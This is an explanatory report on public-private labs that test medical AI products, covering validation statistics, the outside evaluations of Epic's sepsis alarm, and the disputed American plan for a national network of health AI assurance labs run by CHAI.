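# Public-Private Labs That Test AI Products Before They Are Adopted

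## What an AI assurance lab is and what it checks

An AI assurance lab is a facility or partnership that tests AI products for the companies that build them or the organisations that buy them, and reports the results. Companies, hospitals, universities and public bodies run these labs, often jointly. Many of the labs work in medicine, where a typical product uses a patient's record to estimate the chance of a heart attack. A hospital considering buying it needs to know whether the estimates are accurate for its own patients, preferably before any doctor relies on them.

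*A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (2024), published in the medical journal JAMA, called for a public-private network of these labs across the United States. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a private American group that writes standards for medical AI, describes them as independent bodies that test a model before deployment, during its introduction and while it is in use. CHAI now calls them "assurance service providers". Its chief executive, Brian Anderson, said in Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms* that "lab" did not cover the help they also give developers in training models. Other organisations still use the word, including the publicly funded Health AI Assurance Laboratory, which UMass Chan Medical School advertises to developers in *For Companies* as a neutral place for validation.

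### Who tests AI products without a lab

When developers test their own products, they tend to measure what they plan to advertise. *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow*, the October 2025 report of a JAMA meeting, gives the example of software that manages a hospital's billing. Its developer may want to show that the software raises revenue, and may not check what happens to patients.

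The deployer, meaning the hospital or other organisation that uses the product, could run its own check. Many deployers have neither the money nor the expertise, according to Angus and colleagues, who cite Robert Califf, a former head of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Califf does not believe that any American health system can validate an algorithm once it is part of clinical care. Healthcare Innovation's *Survey* reports that in a small sample of 25 executives, 92% said their organisations evaluate outside AI tools before deployment, but only 11 had a data platform or other environment to test them in. The two figures are compatible because "evaluate" covered everything from formal test cases to a limited pilot, and some executives found it hard to test a tool embedded in a vendor's platform.

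Regulators review only some products. In the United States, the FDA reviews software that counts as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions that decision-support software must meet to fall outside that definition. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart trace, and it must work from ordinary medical information. It must also support a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, and let that professional review the basis of each recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for a program that predicts future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same program predicts an event within the next 24 hours, the rules apply, because a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to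 check the basis of the prediction.

FDA review also doesn't guarantee that a device has been tested for its effect on patients' health. Most AI devices reach the American market through the 510(k) route, which requires the developer to show "substantial equivalence" to a device already on sale. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) linked only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered trials, and only three to trials that measured outcomes such as death or serious illness. It found the trials through links on the FDA's summary pages, so it may have missed some, and devices without a registered trial may still have gone through laboratory tests. Buyers often cannot tell what testing was done. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, which covers 691 devices, found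 a sample size for fewer than half of them and an assessment of bias for 8.7%. Some tools reach patients with no published test. One was a sepsis alarm, whose missed cases and false alarms outsiders measured only after hospitals had adopted it.

### One validation from start to finish

The *CHAI Assurance Service Provider Certification Handbook* (Hill, 2025) sets out who does what when a tester (an organisation that is neither developer nor deployer) checks a medical model. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) explains the statistical side, called external validation, which measures a finished model's performance on data not used to build it.

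Testing begins when the developer writes down the product's intended use and the claims made for it. "Estimates, from the record at admission, an adult's risk of dying within 30 days" is a testable claim because it specifies the patients, the moment and the outcome, while "Predicts deterioration" is too vague to test. The developer also freezes a version of the model. Riley and colleagues insist that the tester apply the model exactly as specified, because refitting it to the new data would answer a different question.

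The next step is the test plan, which specifies the patients, the measures and the pass mark. In Hill's scheme the customer, normally the developer, writes the clinical and statistical plans, though a tester that issues validation reports must include the measures in CHAI's framework for that kind of product. The plan has to come before the results, or somebody can pick the analysis that makes the model look better. Riley and colleagues describe how a researcher who sorts patients into groups to compare predicted with actual risk can hide errors by changing the number of groups.

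The tester then needs data from a data holder, typically a hospital system. The holder reads the specification, says whether it has suitable records and quotes a price. If the project goes ahead, the holder prepares the records and attests that they match what the customer asked for. The records must contain at least every input the model uses and the outcome that actually followed. They should also resemble the patients on whom the deployer will use the product. UK Biobank, a large British research collection, recruited people aged 40 to 69, so a test on its data doesn't show how well a model works for anyone older or younger. A model meant for use before surgery must also not be given measurements from the operation.

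Running the model requires bringing it and the data together. The Worcester Business Journal reports that at UMass Chan, companies package their AI in a software container that runs inside the lab's facility, often on data from the university's partner hospitals. Some developers offer access only through their own server, so the records must be sent there unless the parties agree on a secure environment between them. Either way, Hill requires the tester to keep an auditable record linking the model version to the data set and the data holder's attestation.

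The tester compares the results with the pass mark and writes a report for the customer, often in the form of a model card, a short standard document that gives a model's intended use, test results and known limits. If the customer passes the report on to a hospital, the purchasing committee may act on it. A careful committee would then also test the product on the hospital's own data, a step called local validation. CHAI's *Building Trust in Health AI* presents the labs as a complement to local validation and monitoring.

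### Measuring quality

Many medical models give each patient a score between 0 and 1, presented as a probability, and flag everyone at or above a cut-off called the decision threshold. Comparing the flags with actual outcomes puts each patient in one of four cells. For example, an invented hospital has 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease.

| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
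|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 true positives (TP) | 180 false positives (FP) | 260 |
| Not flagged | 20 false negatives (FN) | 720 true negatives (TN) | 740 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Plain accuracy, the share of patients whom the model classifies correctly, is 800 out of 1,000, or 80%. A model that never flagged anybody would score 90%, which is why testers look at other measures:

- Sensitivity, the share of true cases that the model flags: TP / (TP + FN) = 80 / 100 = 80%.
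- Specificity, the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged: TN / (TN + FP) = 720 / 900 = 80%.
- Positive predictive value, the share of its alarms that are correct: TP / (TP + FP) = 80 / 260 = 31%.

Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the disease is. If the model moved to a second hospital where only 20 in 1,000 patients have the disease, and its sensitivity and specificity stayed at 80%, it would flag 16 true cases and 196 patients without it. Under 8% of its alarms would be correct. Staff there would answer about thirteen alarms to find one case, compared with about three at the first hospital.

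All these figures change when someone moves the decision threshold. The AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", does not depend on any one threshold. It is the probability that the model scores a random true case above a random non-case:

AUROC = P(score of a case > score of a non-case), with ties counting as half.

The first hospital has 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs, and the tester works out the share that the model ranks correctly. A coin toss gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, use the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. On 894 women from outside its training data, its AUROC was 0.91. They point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the ranking and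 the AUROC unchanged, but a woman almost certain to have cancer would look safe. They conclude that no AUROC value is high enough to make a model "useful".

Calibration is the property that such a model would lack. A model is well calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a 20% risk, about 20% turn out to have the event, and likewise at every other level:

P(event | predicted risk = r) = r, for every r.

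The crudest check divides the number of observed events by the number expected, which is the sum of all the predicted risks. A ratio of 1 means that the model is right on average, but it can still be wrong for patients at particular levels of risk. Riley and colleagues tested a model of death after a heart attack on 38,642 patients and got a ratio of 1.01 and an AUROC of 0.81, both respectable. Their calibration plot, which compares observed with predicted risk across the whole range, showed that the model overestimated risk for patients with predicted risks above 20%. *Early warning scores for detecting deterioration in adult hospital patients*, a 2020 review, found that 82% of external validation articles reported how well a score separated patients, but only 18% reported any assessment of calibration.

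### Safety, privacy and reliability

Testing for safety means asking which errors do harm and how much. Sending a woman with a benign tumour for advanced surgery is bad, but missing a malignant tumour is usually worse. Van Calster and colleagues build that judgement into the decision threshold. A threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. Clinicians from different countries put the acceptable range for ADNEX between 5% and 40%, which means accepting up to 19 unnecessary operations per necessary one at the lowest threshold and 1.5 at the highest. Any pass mark therefore depends partly on a value judgement that statistics alone cannot settle.

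A measure called net benefit turns the judgement into a score. For threshold t and n patients,

net benefit = TP / n − (FP / n) × t / (1 − t),

and flagging nobody scores zero. At a threshold of 10%, the first invented hospital gets 0.08 − 0.18 / 9 = 0.06. The second gets 0.016 − 0.196 / 9, slightly below zero. With identical sensitivity and specificity, the product helps patients in one place and leaves them worse off than no product in the other.

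The output of products that write text, such as the "AI scribes" that draft notes from a consultation, doesn't fit neatly into a four-cell table, so someone has to read a sample and grade each mistake by how it could harm the patient. People also misread correct output. Adrian Zai, who co-leads the UMass Chan lab, told the Worcester Business Journal that its staff check whether clinicians understand a tool's output and put it in context.

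Privacy covers two risks. One is that the test itself exposes patients' records. Hill requires testers to hold a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an outside auditor examines how an organisation's security controls worked over a period of time, but makes some allowance for testers still working towards one. The other risk is leakage: a model can retain traces of the records it was trained on. A tester can look for this by trying to get a text model to reproduce training records, or by checking whether a model's outputs reveal which patients were in the training set. The second check requires the developer to disclose who those patients were. CHAI's security requirement covers safekeeping during the test, so a tester can meet it without looking for leakage.

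Reliability means that the results hold when circumstances change. Testers repeat the measurements at several sites and separately for groups such as women and men or different ethnic groups, though estimates quickly become imprecise when groups are small. Of the 34 trials that Abulibdeh and colleagues found, only nine reported any breakdown by group. Testers can also alter the inputs, for instance by deleting a laboratory value or blurring an image, and see how much the output changes. It is harder to test whether results hold over time. ADNEX's developers used patients recruited between 1999 and 2012, and the validation used women recruited between 2015 and 2019. This is good evidence that the model still worked in the later period, but little evidence that it will work for the next ten years. Angus and colleagues note that some tools keep learning in use and can get better or worse as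 a result. Only post-deployment monitoring, which means continuing to measure the product while it is in use, can detect those changes.

### Testing, certification, accreditation and approval

A test produces measurements, while certification is a formal statement that a product, process or organisation meets requirements that have already been written. Accreditation is a statement that a tester or certifier is competent. Legal market approval is permission to sell a product, under the authority of the state. In the United States, the FDA grants it for medical devices. In the European Union, member states designate organisations called notified bodies to assess certain products before sale.

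CHAI says it "certifies" testers, which can be confusing because Hill defines this as recognising their competence, ordinarily called accreditation. A hospital that sees "CHAI-certified" on a report therefore learns about the lab but not yet about the product. The sanctions also apply to the lab, which gets a written warning for breaking the conflict-of-interest policy, then three months off CHAI's list, then removal with a chance to return after a year.

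A voluntary lab can test a product, and can certify it if there are published requirements to certify against. It cannot credibly accredit itself or approve a product for sale, and Hill states that CHAI certification does not replace clearance by a regulator. The FDA does not supervise the labs either. Troy Tazbaz, as director of the FDA's Digital Health Center of Excellence, said that the agency lacks the authority to regulate them, according to Medtech Insight's *AI Assurance Lab Concept Leaves Potential Regulatory Gap*. A lab's results can still reach the FDA, since a developer may design the test to meet the needs of a regulatory submission.

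### Four questions for every lab

Labs that run similar statistics can differ greatly in how much a buyer should trust them. Much of the difference depends on who pays, who chooses the test, who sees the result, and what happens when a product fails.

Who pays for testing matters because a tester paid by developers wants their repeat business. Hill forbids financial incentives tied to a particular result and requires testers to disclose conflicts of interest, but neither rule removes the incentive to keep developers as customers. Deployers, governments or a lab's members can pay instead, though each has its own reasons to prefer a particular result or a quick one.

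Whoever chooses the test can decide much of the outcome without falsifying anything. For example, if the data specification leaves out patients over 80, the report can be accurate for everyone else but won't show how well the product works for them. CHAI's customer writes the data specification and has final responsibility for accepting the data's quality, so readers of the report need to see the specification as well as the scores.

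CHAI's rules keep test results confidential unless the customer agrees in writing to share them, and publication in CHAI's planned national registry is optional. If developers publish passes and withhold failures, the public record will make tested products look better than they are.

A developer whose product fails may lose a sale, a certificate or access to a market, or it may lose nothing. Under CHAI's handbook, a developer whose model misses the pass mark can fix the model and pay for another test. It can also set the report aside and keep selling the model, unless a regulator prevents it.

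## A sepsis alarm tested by outsiders after it was in use

Epic Systems sells the electronic record software that 56% of American hospitals and health systems used in 2021. In 2018 it released an alarm called the Epic Sepsis Model. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. About a third of the patients who die in American hospitals have it, and early antibiotics and fluids save lives. The model reads each patient's record every 15 minutes and produces a score from 0 to 100. If the score reaches a threshold the hospital sets, staff get an alert.

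Epic developed the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The company reported a respectable AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals were already using the alarm when researchers at the University of Michigan published their own AUROC for it.

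### The 2021 study

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with patients' outcomes in 38,455 stays at the university's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays, or 6.6%. The model's AUROC was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

Michigan had set its threshold at a score of 6. At that level the model flagged 6,971 stays, 18% of the total, and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases. It therefore caught 843 cases and raised 6,128 false alarms among the 35,903 stays without sepsis. The other measures follow:

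- Sensitivity: 843 / 2,552 = 33%.
- Specificity: (35,903 − 6,128) / 35,903 = 83%.
- Positive predictive value: 843 / 6,971 = 12%.

Staff would have needed to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, even if they responded only to the first alert for each. Often, a colleague would already have started treating that patient. Only 183 of the patients with sepsis whom the model flagged had not received antibiotics promptly, so roughly one flagged hospital stay in 38 offered a chance to speed up treatment.

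Michigan's threshold was within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended, and changing it would not have solved the model's problems. Raising it would have reduced false alarms but missed even more cases, and lowering it would have had the opposite effect.

### Why Epic's own figure was higher

Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that his team and Epic had defined sepsis and its onset differently. He did not accuse Epic of miscalculating. Epic had counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, although billing practices vary between hospitals and even between departments. It had also dated the onset of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Michigan's definition was closer to those used by federal health agencies.

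The choice of sepsis definition can account for a gap this large. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites another outside study that identified cases by diagnosis codes. In that study, the same model had an AUROC of 0.83, at the top of Epic's range.

The timing of the predictions matters even more. A clinician who suspects sepsis orders tests and drugs, and those orders enter the record that the model uses. The original version included antibiotics among its inputs, so it could be credited with "predicting" a case that a doctor had already begun to treat. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much of the model's performance came from such predictions. They scored the model three times on 77,582 stays at Michigan, each time excluding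 more of the late predictions. They treated an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test common in suspected sepsis) as a sign that treatment had begun.

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

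Before doctors had acted, Epic's model did no better than chance. In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had acted before the patient met the formal criteria. Part of the drop in performance occurred because a patient's record holds less information early in a stay. A simple comparison model that ignored doctors' orders also got worse, from 0.60 to 0.51, but its performance fell less than Epic's.

Epic responded that other organisations had used the model in different workflows and published good results for patients, Becker's reported in *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*. Dutta and colleagues describe some support for this, a before-and-after study in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% after the alert was introduced. They explain that this is weak evidence because the study identified patients through billing codes, and a hospital that pays more attention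 to sepsis will record more mild cases, which by itself lowers the death rate. Kamran and colleagues cite a different study, in which the model did not improve the time to antibiotics.

### The same alarm in a different hospital

Suppose that Michigan's sensitivity of 33% and specificity of 83% held everywhere. The share of correct alarms would still vary with p, the proportion of stays in which sepsis occurs:

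positive predictive value = 0.33p / (0.33p + 0.17(1 − p)).

For every 1,000 stays, this gives:

| Stays with sepsis | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms correct | Cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7 | 167 | 4% | 13 |
| 6.6% | 22 | 159 | 12% | 44 |
| 15% | 50 | 145 | 26% | 100 |

Staff at the first hospital would assess about 26 flagged patients for each case they found, and might reasonably start ignoring the alarm. Staff at the third would assess four for each case, and might be happier with the product even though it would miss 100 cases per 1,000 stays.

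In practice, sensitivity and specificity also change, and they often get worse where sepsis is common. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals in one network, in which the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. One likely reason is that very sick patients resemble each other. In an emergency department, a racing pulse and low blood pressure distinguish a few people from the rest. In intensive care, almost everybody has abnormal readings, so those readings help less in identifying sepsis.

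Hospitals also treat patients differently. If one orders blood cultures at the first sign of fever and another waits, a model that learns from these orders will produce different scores for similar patients. Coding affects the test itself because it determines which patients count as having sepsis.

Performance can also change within one hospital. Michigan switched off its sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* suggests that the change in patients may have made the model less accurate, but adds that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when a hospital is short of resources.

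A review by researchers at Northwell Health, a New York hospital group, combined the outside tests of several Epic prediction tools. TechTarget reports that the sepsis model's average AUROC was 0.65, close to Michigan's original result.

### The second version

Epic released a new version in November 2022. It replaced the original formula, a form of logistic regression, with a large set of decision trees whose outputs the program adds together. Epic trained the new model on cases that met Sepsis-3, a definition common in clinical research that requires both suspected infection and organ dysfunction. Hospitals can retrain it on data from their own past patients.

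*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version of Epic's sepsis model on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had retrained it. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, which is consistent with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. The old version, running silently on the same patients, scored between 0.65 and 0.84, and the new one outperformed it at every site and threshold.

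The improvement is real, but most alarms are still false. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of alarms were correct. The threshold needed varied from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's setting could catch a very different share of cases. The results also complicate the table above, because sepsis was less than half as common at MetroHealth in Cleveland as at Michigan among the encounters tested, yet 20% of MetroHealth's alarms were correct, against 13% at Michigan. The model was much better at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it at MetroHealth, which more than made up for the disease being rarer there.

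The new version's performance depends partly on how fast a hospital works, because it can't give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. The researchers therefore left out patients who developed sepsis within that hour and had no count, which removed 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If those patients count as missed, the model caught about 42% of Michigan's cases in advance rather than 60%.

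Dutta and colleagues report that Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, retrained the new version and, unlike the first hospitals, ran it silently on 198,494 encounters before considering whether to show the scores to clinicians. The AUROC was 0.89 under the Sepsis-3 definition, 0.94 under the definition behind Medicare's quality reporting and 0.85 under one for public health surveillance. The number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 depending on the definition. At a threshold that balanced missed cases against false alarms, the model flagged 21% of encounters, and about 11% of the flags were correct.

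The new version also seems to rely less on doctors' suspicions. Its results under Sepsis-3 held up when Dutta and colleagues kept only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics or blood cultures, but its AUROC fell to 0.75 when they kept only predictions made before the first lactate test.

A hospital that looks only at per-patient results may underestimate the number of alerts. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the new version without retraining at three hospitals near Boston. They first took the highest score for each patient, as most studies do, and got an AUROC of 0.86 with six false alerts for every true one. They then checked, hour by hour, whether sepsis followed within eight hours, which is closer to what a nurse on a ward experiences. This gave an AUROC of 0.62,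 with 24 false alerts for every true one.

More than 100 health care organisations were still using the original version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study reported a bad result. By Epic's count, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version.

### One central test or many local ones

If results vary this much, a particular hospital may learn little from a test at a central lab. In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) go further, arguing that nobody should judge a model's safety from external validation alone. Testers often choose data because they are available, rather than because they resemble the patients the product will be used on. Many models also depend on how a hospital delivers care. Youssef and colleagues write that if a model that predicts readmissions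 worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, one would have to ask how that was possible.

They want each hospital to test a model on its own past records, then run it silently and compare its output with what happens to patients. The hospital would adjust the model using data from the silent run and keep testing it for as long as it is in use. This local testing could also take account of how staff respond to alerts, unlike a test on stored records elsewhere. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) gives a more general reason for repeated testing: patients and measurement methods differ between places and change over time.

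The sepsis studies support much of this. A central lab could not have told Emory to set its threshold at 37, or warned Michigan in 2019 about the spring of 2020. But it could have found, before the product went on sale, that the original model depended on treatment orders. Kamran and colleagues exposed this design fault with one hospital's records and the time of each order. A lab could also have found the false alarms. In the 2026 study, with the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, no more than 14% of the original version's alarms were correct at any of the four sites.

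A central test could also have given a misleading result. A lab that accepted Epic's definition of sepsis might have confirmed Epic's figure, and a lab with data from a single hospital might have picked the one where the old model scored 0.84. A useful test would have needed several hospitals and a tester free to choose the definition of sepsis and the cut-off time. Local testing could also produce a flattering result if the hospital copied the developer's definition.

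Some models do perform well outside the health system that developed them. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested Sepsis Watch, a model from Duke Health in North Carolina, on 205,005 encounters at another health system's emergency departments and found an AUROC between 0.906 and 0.960. A buyer can learn from an external test which products have performed well at a new site at least once, and which have failed so badly that a local trial would be a waste of time.

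Relying on local tests alone also assumes that hospitals carry them out. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analysed a national survey of American hospitals. Of those using predictive AI in 2024, 82% had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy and 74% for bias, while 71% had evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy and 57% for bias. Only 58% monitored all or most of their models after introducing them. The true shares are probably lower, because hospitals reported on themselves and about half of those invited did not respond.

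Testing is becoming more common. In 2023, the share of hospitals testing all or most of their models was 63% for accuracy and 44% for bias. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* gives nearly identical figures for that year, 61% and 44%, for evaluation on a hospital's own data.

Small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to test for either. Sanford Health, which runs 48 medical centres in the American Midwest, has data analysts who validate new AI products before anyone uses them. David Newman, its chief medical officer for virtual care, told Axios (*Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works*) that this takes a lot of staff time and money, still relies on outside studies, and is hardly sustainable for smaller health systems.

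## The American plan for a national network of health AI labs

In 2023, Michael Pencina of Duke University and other researchers argued that hospitals should test AI models on their own records. In December of that year, he and eight co-authors also proposed a set of shared labs in *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories*. The two ideas can be reconciled. Pencina and his co-authors wanted many labs rather than one national organisation, partly because models need local testing. CHAI later suggested that each lab hold data from its own part of the country.

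Two of the authors were serving federal officials: Micky Tripathi, the national coordinator for health information technology, and Troy Tazbaz, director of the FDA's Digital Health Center of Excellence. Among the others, John Halamka, president of Mayo Clinic Platform, chaired CHAI's board, Nigam Shah and Suchi Saria were board members, and Brian Anderson soon became its chief executive. The people proposing the labs therefore included officials who might rely on them and executives whose hospitals might host them.

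### What the labs would have done

The plan was intended especially for software that regulators do not review, such as programs for billing and scheduling and models for detecting early signs of disease, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Increased Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*. Earlier research had found more than 200 recommendations for reporting a model's performance or describing its data, but trials used such different criteria that buyers could hardly compare one product with another. The labs would apply agreed methods and enter the results in a public national registry.

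A lab would first test a model's accuracy and bias in one specific use, then look at the results for different groups of patients. It could also study how clinicians work with the product and simulate its use under a hospital's own policies and staffing. For example, a simulation of a sepsis alarm might show in advance that the nurses on a ward could not answer all the alerts. The lab would keep monitoring the product after hospitals started using it.

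Under the plan, labs would also help developers correct faults such as bias. Developers would probably welcome the help, but a lab that has helped to fix a model is badly placed to judge the fix.

*Is Your AI Algorithm Ready for Prime Time?* (Halamka and Cerrato, 2024) gives reasons for preferring a network with public and private members. There were too many kinds of model for one national body, and the models needed continued checking after adoption. If every hospital built its own lab, small hospitals would fall behind because they lack the resources of large academic centres. Large AI developers could run commercial labs, but Halamka and Cerrato considered this "not an ideal situation for ethical reasons".

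The paper also considers government labs and helping developers do more local testing themselves. Robert Califf, then the FDA's commissioner, said his agency did not have enough staff to police AI and saw a system led by the private sector as a way around the shortage, Ruth Reader (2024) reported for Politico.

The JAMA paper recommended a modest start, with a few labs trying different approaches. CHAI soon announced something much larger.

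### Thirty labs in a year

CHAI began in 2021 as a small group of volunteers and relaunched as a nonprofit in March 2024. It was to oversee a nationwide network of testing labs at Duke, the Mayo Clinic, Stanford and other member institutions, according to Duke University's *Formation of Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) as a Nonprofit*. That month Anderson told a seminar that he expected about 30 labs to be set up within the year, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Envisions Federated Network of 30 Assurance Labs*. He compared them to the labs that certify household appliances and to the magazine Consumer Reports. Every model they tested was to get a report card in a public registry, but CHAI's later rules for testers made publication optional.

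Some of the money came from the founding health systems, including Duke, the Mayo Clinic, Stanford and Johns Hopkins, which pledged $1.25 million, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*. It is unclear from the article whether that was the total or the amount each pledged. One start-up told the reporter that some young companies share revenue with CHAI instead of paying a membership fee. CHAI has not disclosed the terms, but revenue sharing gives it a financial interest in companies whose products its labs might test.

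Tripathi and Tazbaz joined CHAI's board as nonvoting members. Fierce Healthcare mistakenly describes Tazbaz as the new head of the FDA's Center for Devices and Radiological Health. Jeffrey Shuren held that post when he testified to Congress in May 2024, according to the Office of Rep. Hudson's *House Members Question FDA Officials on Lab-Developed Tests, Missed Deadlines* (2024).

Both officials left the board in July 2024. Tripathi said he left because he had become chief AI officer at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes the FDA. The FDA said it no longer needed to engage with CHAI "at that level". Gizmodo's *Inside the AI Healthcare Coalition That the Trump Admin Hates* reports that the officials cited conflicts of interest.

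The Biden administration kept promoting the labs anyway. In September 2024 Andrea Palm, the deputy secretary of HHS, announced that the administration would launch a national network. Anderson told Fierce Healthcare that he did not know what her announcement meant, so the public and private partners cannot have been working closely together.

HHS published its AI strategy in January 2025, days before Donald Trump took office. In it, the department cited the JAMA paper and anticipated a need for "a public/private approach to quality assurance". It also raised the possibility of federal rules to encourage private validation but did not commit to them, writing only that it "may consider" where such rules would be appropriate.

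### Competitors as judges

The most persistent objection was that the labs would let established companies and hospitals judge their competitors. Julie Yoo, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, told Reader that several of the proposed reviewers ran their own AI incubators. A start-up might have to submit its product to a university that was developing a competing one. Punit Soni, who runs a company that makes AI assistants for doctors, feared regulatory capture, in which the large technology companies among CHAI's partners would gain control of the rules meant to restrain them.

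Mariannette Miller-Meeks, a Republican congresswoman, made the same charge at a House hearing in May 2024. She pointed out that Google and Microsoft were founding members and that the Mayo Clinic, where some of CHAI's leaders worked, had more than 200 AI deployments. According to Fox, in *Republicans want changes from HHS on AI assurance labs*, Halamka had told a conference two months earlier that Mayo already had an assurance lab, which tested both commercial algorithms and Mayo's own.

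CHAI replied that anyone could join. In March 2024 Anderson told Reader that CHAI would be a failure if only universities and big technology companies led it. By October 2025 CHAI had 3,000 member organisations, and he told Gizmodo that 700 of them were start-ups. Each company gets only one seat in a working group, so start-ups outnumber the big companies there. Founding partners, however, have guaranteed seats on an advisory board that reports to the directors.

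These figures are relevant to the complaint about who writes the standards, but they do not help a start-up whose product goes to a competitor's lab. CHAI said that Google and Microsoft would not validate smaller rivals' products, although the labs would probably be existing AI companies, health systems and academic centres. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI members hash out remaining questions about AI assurance labs* reports that a CHAI employee suggested copying the detailed conflict-of-interest disclosures used in manufacturing when members met in October 2024. Disclosure would let a hospital treat a suspicious result with caution, but the start-up would still have shown its product to a rival.

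CHAI had a better answer to the worry about trade secrets. It planned to certify only labs that could protect a developer's intellectual property. Labs could do this with confidential computing, a method CHAI suggested, which runs a model in a sealed environment that the lab's staff cannot look into. On the model card, developers are asked for a general description of the training data and methods rather than the data themselves. Companies and health systems at the October meeting were still uneasy about working with a lab inside a competing institution.

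Critics also expected the cost of testing to fall hardest on small companies. Halamka promised membership fees on a sliding scale, and Anderson argued that tests on stored patient records would be cheaper than clinical trials at several hospitals. Shamim Nemati, who studies medical AI at the University of California San Diego, objected to the labs and instead preferred government-regulated trials in a variety of settings, not just large academic centres. Tests on stored records cannot show whether doctors act on a model's advice or whether patients do better. The prospective studies in the JAMA proposal would have filled part of that gap but cost more.

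### Whether CHAI was doing the FDA's job

In June 2024, Republican lawmakers wrote to the FDA about its part in the project and asked how the labs' work would differ from the agency's authority to approve medical devices. They supported the FDA's objectives but warned against handing its responsibilities to groups that did not guarantee small businesses a place in their governance. HIStalk's *Healthcare AI News 6/19/24* (2024) notes that the lawmakers also objected to the large health systems in CHAI that were incubating their own AI businesses.

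Shuren had already told Miller-Meeks at the May hearing that the FDA might take useful work by CHAI into account, "but they don't work for us, we don't work for them". CHAI's website described the labs as "purely led by the private sector" and outside any government regulatory process, even though the project began as a public-private partnership and Anderson was still calling CHAI one in October 2025.

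Miller-Meeks and three other Republicans wrote to Tripathi at the end of 2024, asking HHS to withdraw its support. They were particularly troubled by the idea of fee-charging labs made up of competing companies. They sent eleven questions and asked for answers by 20 December, a month before the change of government.

CHAI never had legal power over anyone's product. But companies can find it hard to refuse a voluntary test if hospitals insist on it, or if the government writes rules that reward it, as the January 2025 strategy considered. Small companies would then have had good reason to care who ran the labs.

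One way to avoid this problem is to give the work to public bodies. *Misaligned by design*, a proposal for testing generative AI in Nordic primary care, adopts the American labs' tasks but assigns them to national medicines agencies, notified bodies and research networks. This would resolve the complaint about outsourcing if the agencies had the staff that Califf said the FDA lacked.

### No agreement on who would pay

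About 80 people from CHAI's member organisations met in Las Vegas in October 2024 to discuss the labs. Roughly 32 organisations were interested in becoming labs, and CHAI had promised to announce the first two by the end of the year. The participants were still asking who the labs' customers would be.

They agreed that a developer preparing for FDA review could use independent results and would pay for them. But many products never go to the FDA, and some of the most prolific builders of algorithms are hospitals such as Duke, Mayo and Stanford. It was unclear whether a hospital would send a lab a model it had built on its own data and meant to use only on its own patients.

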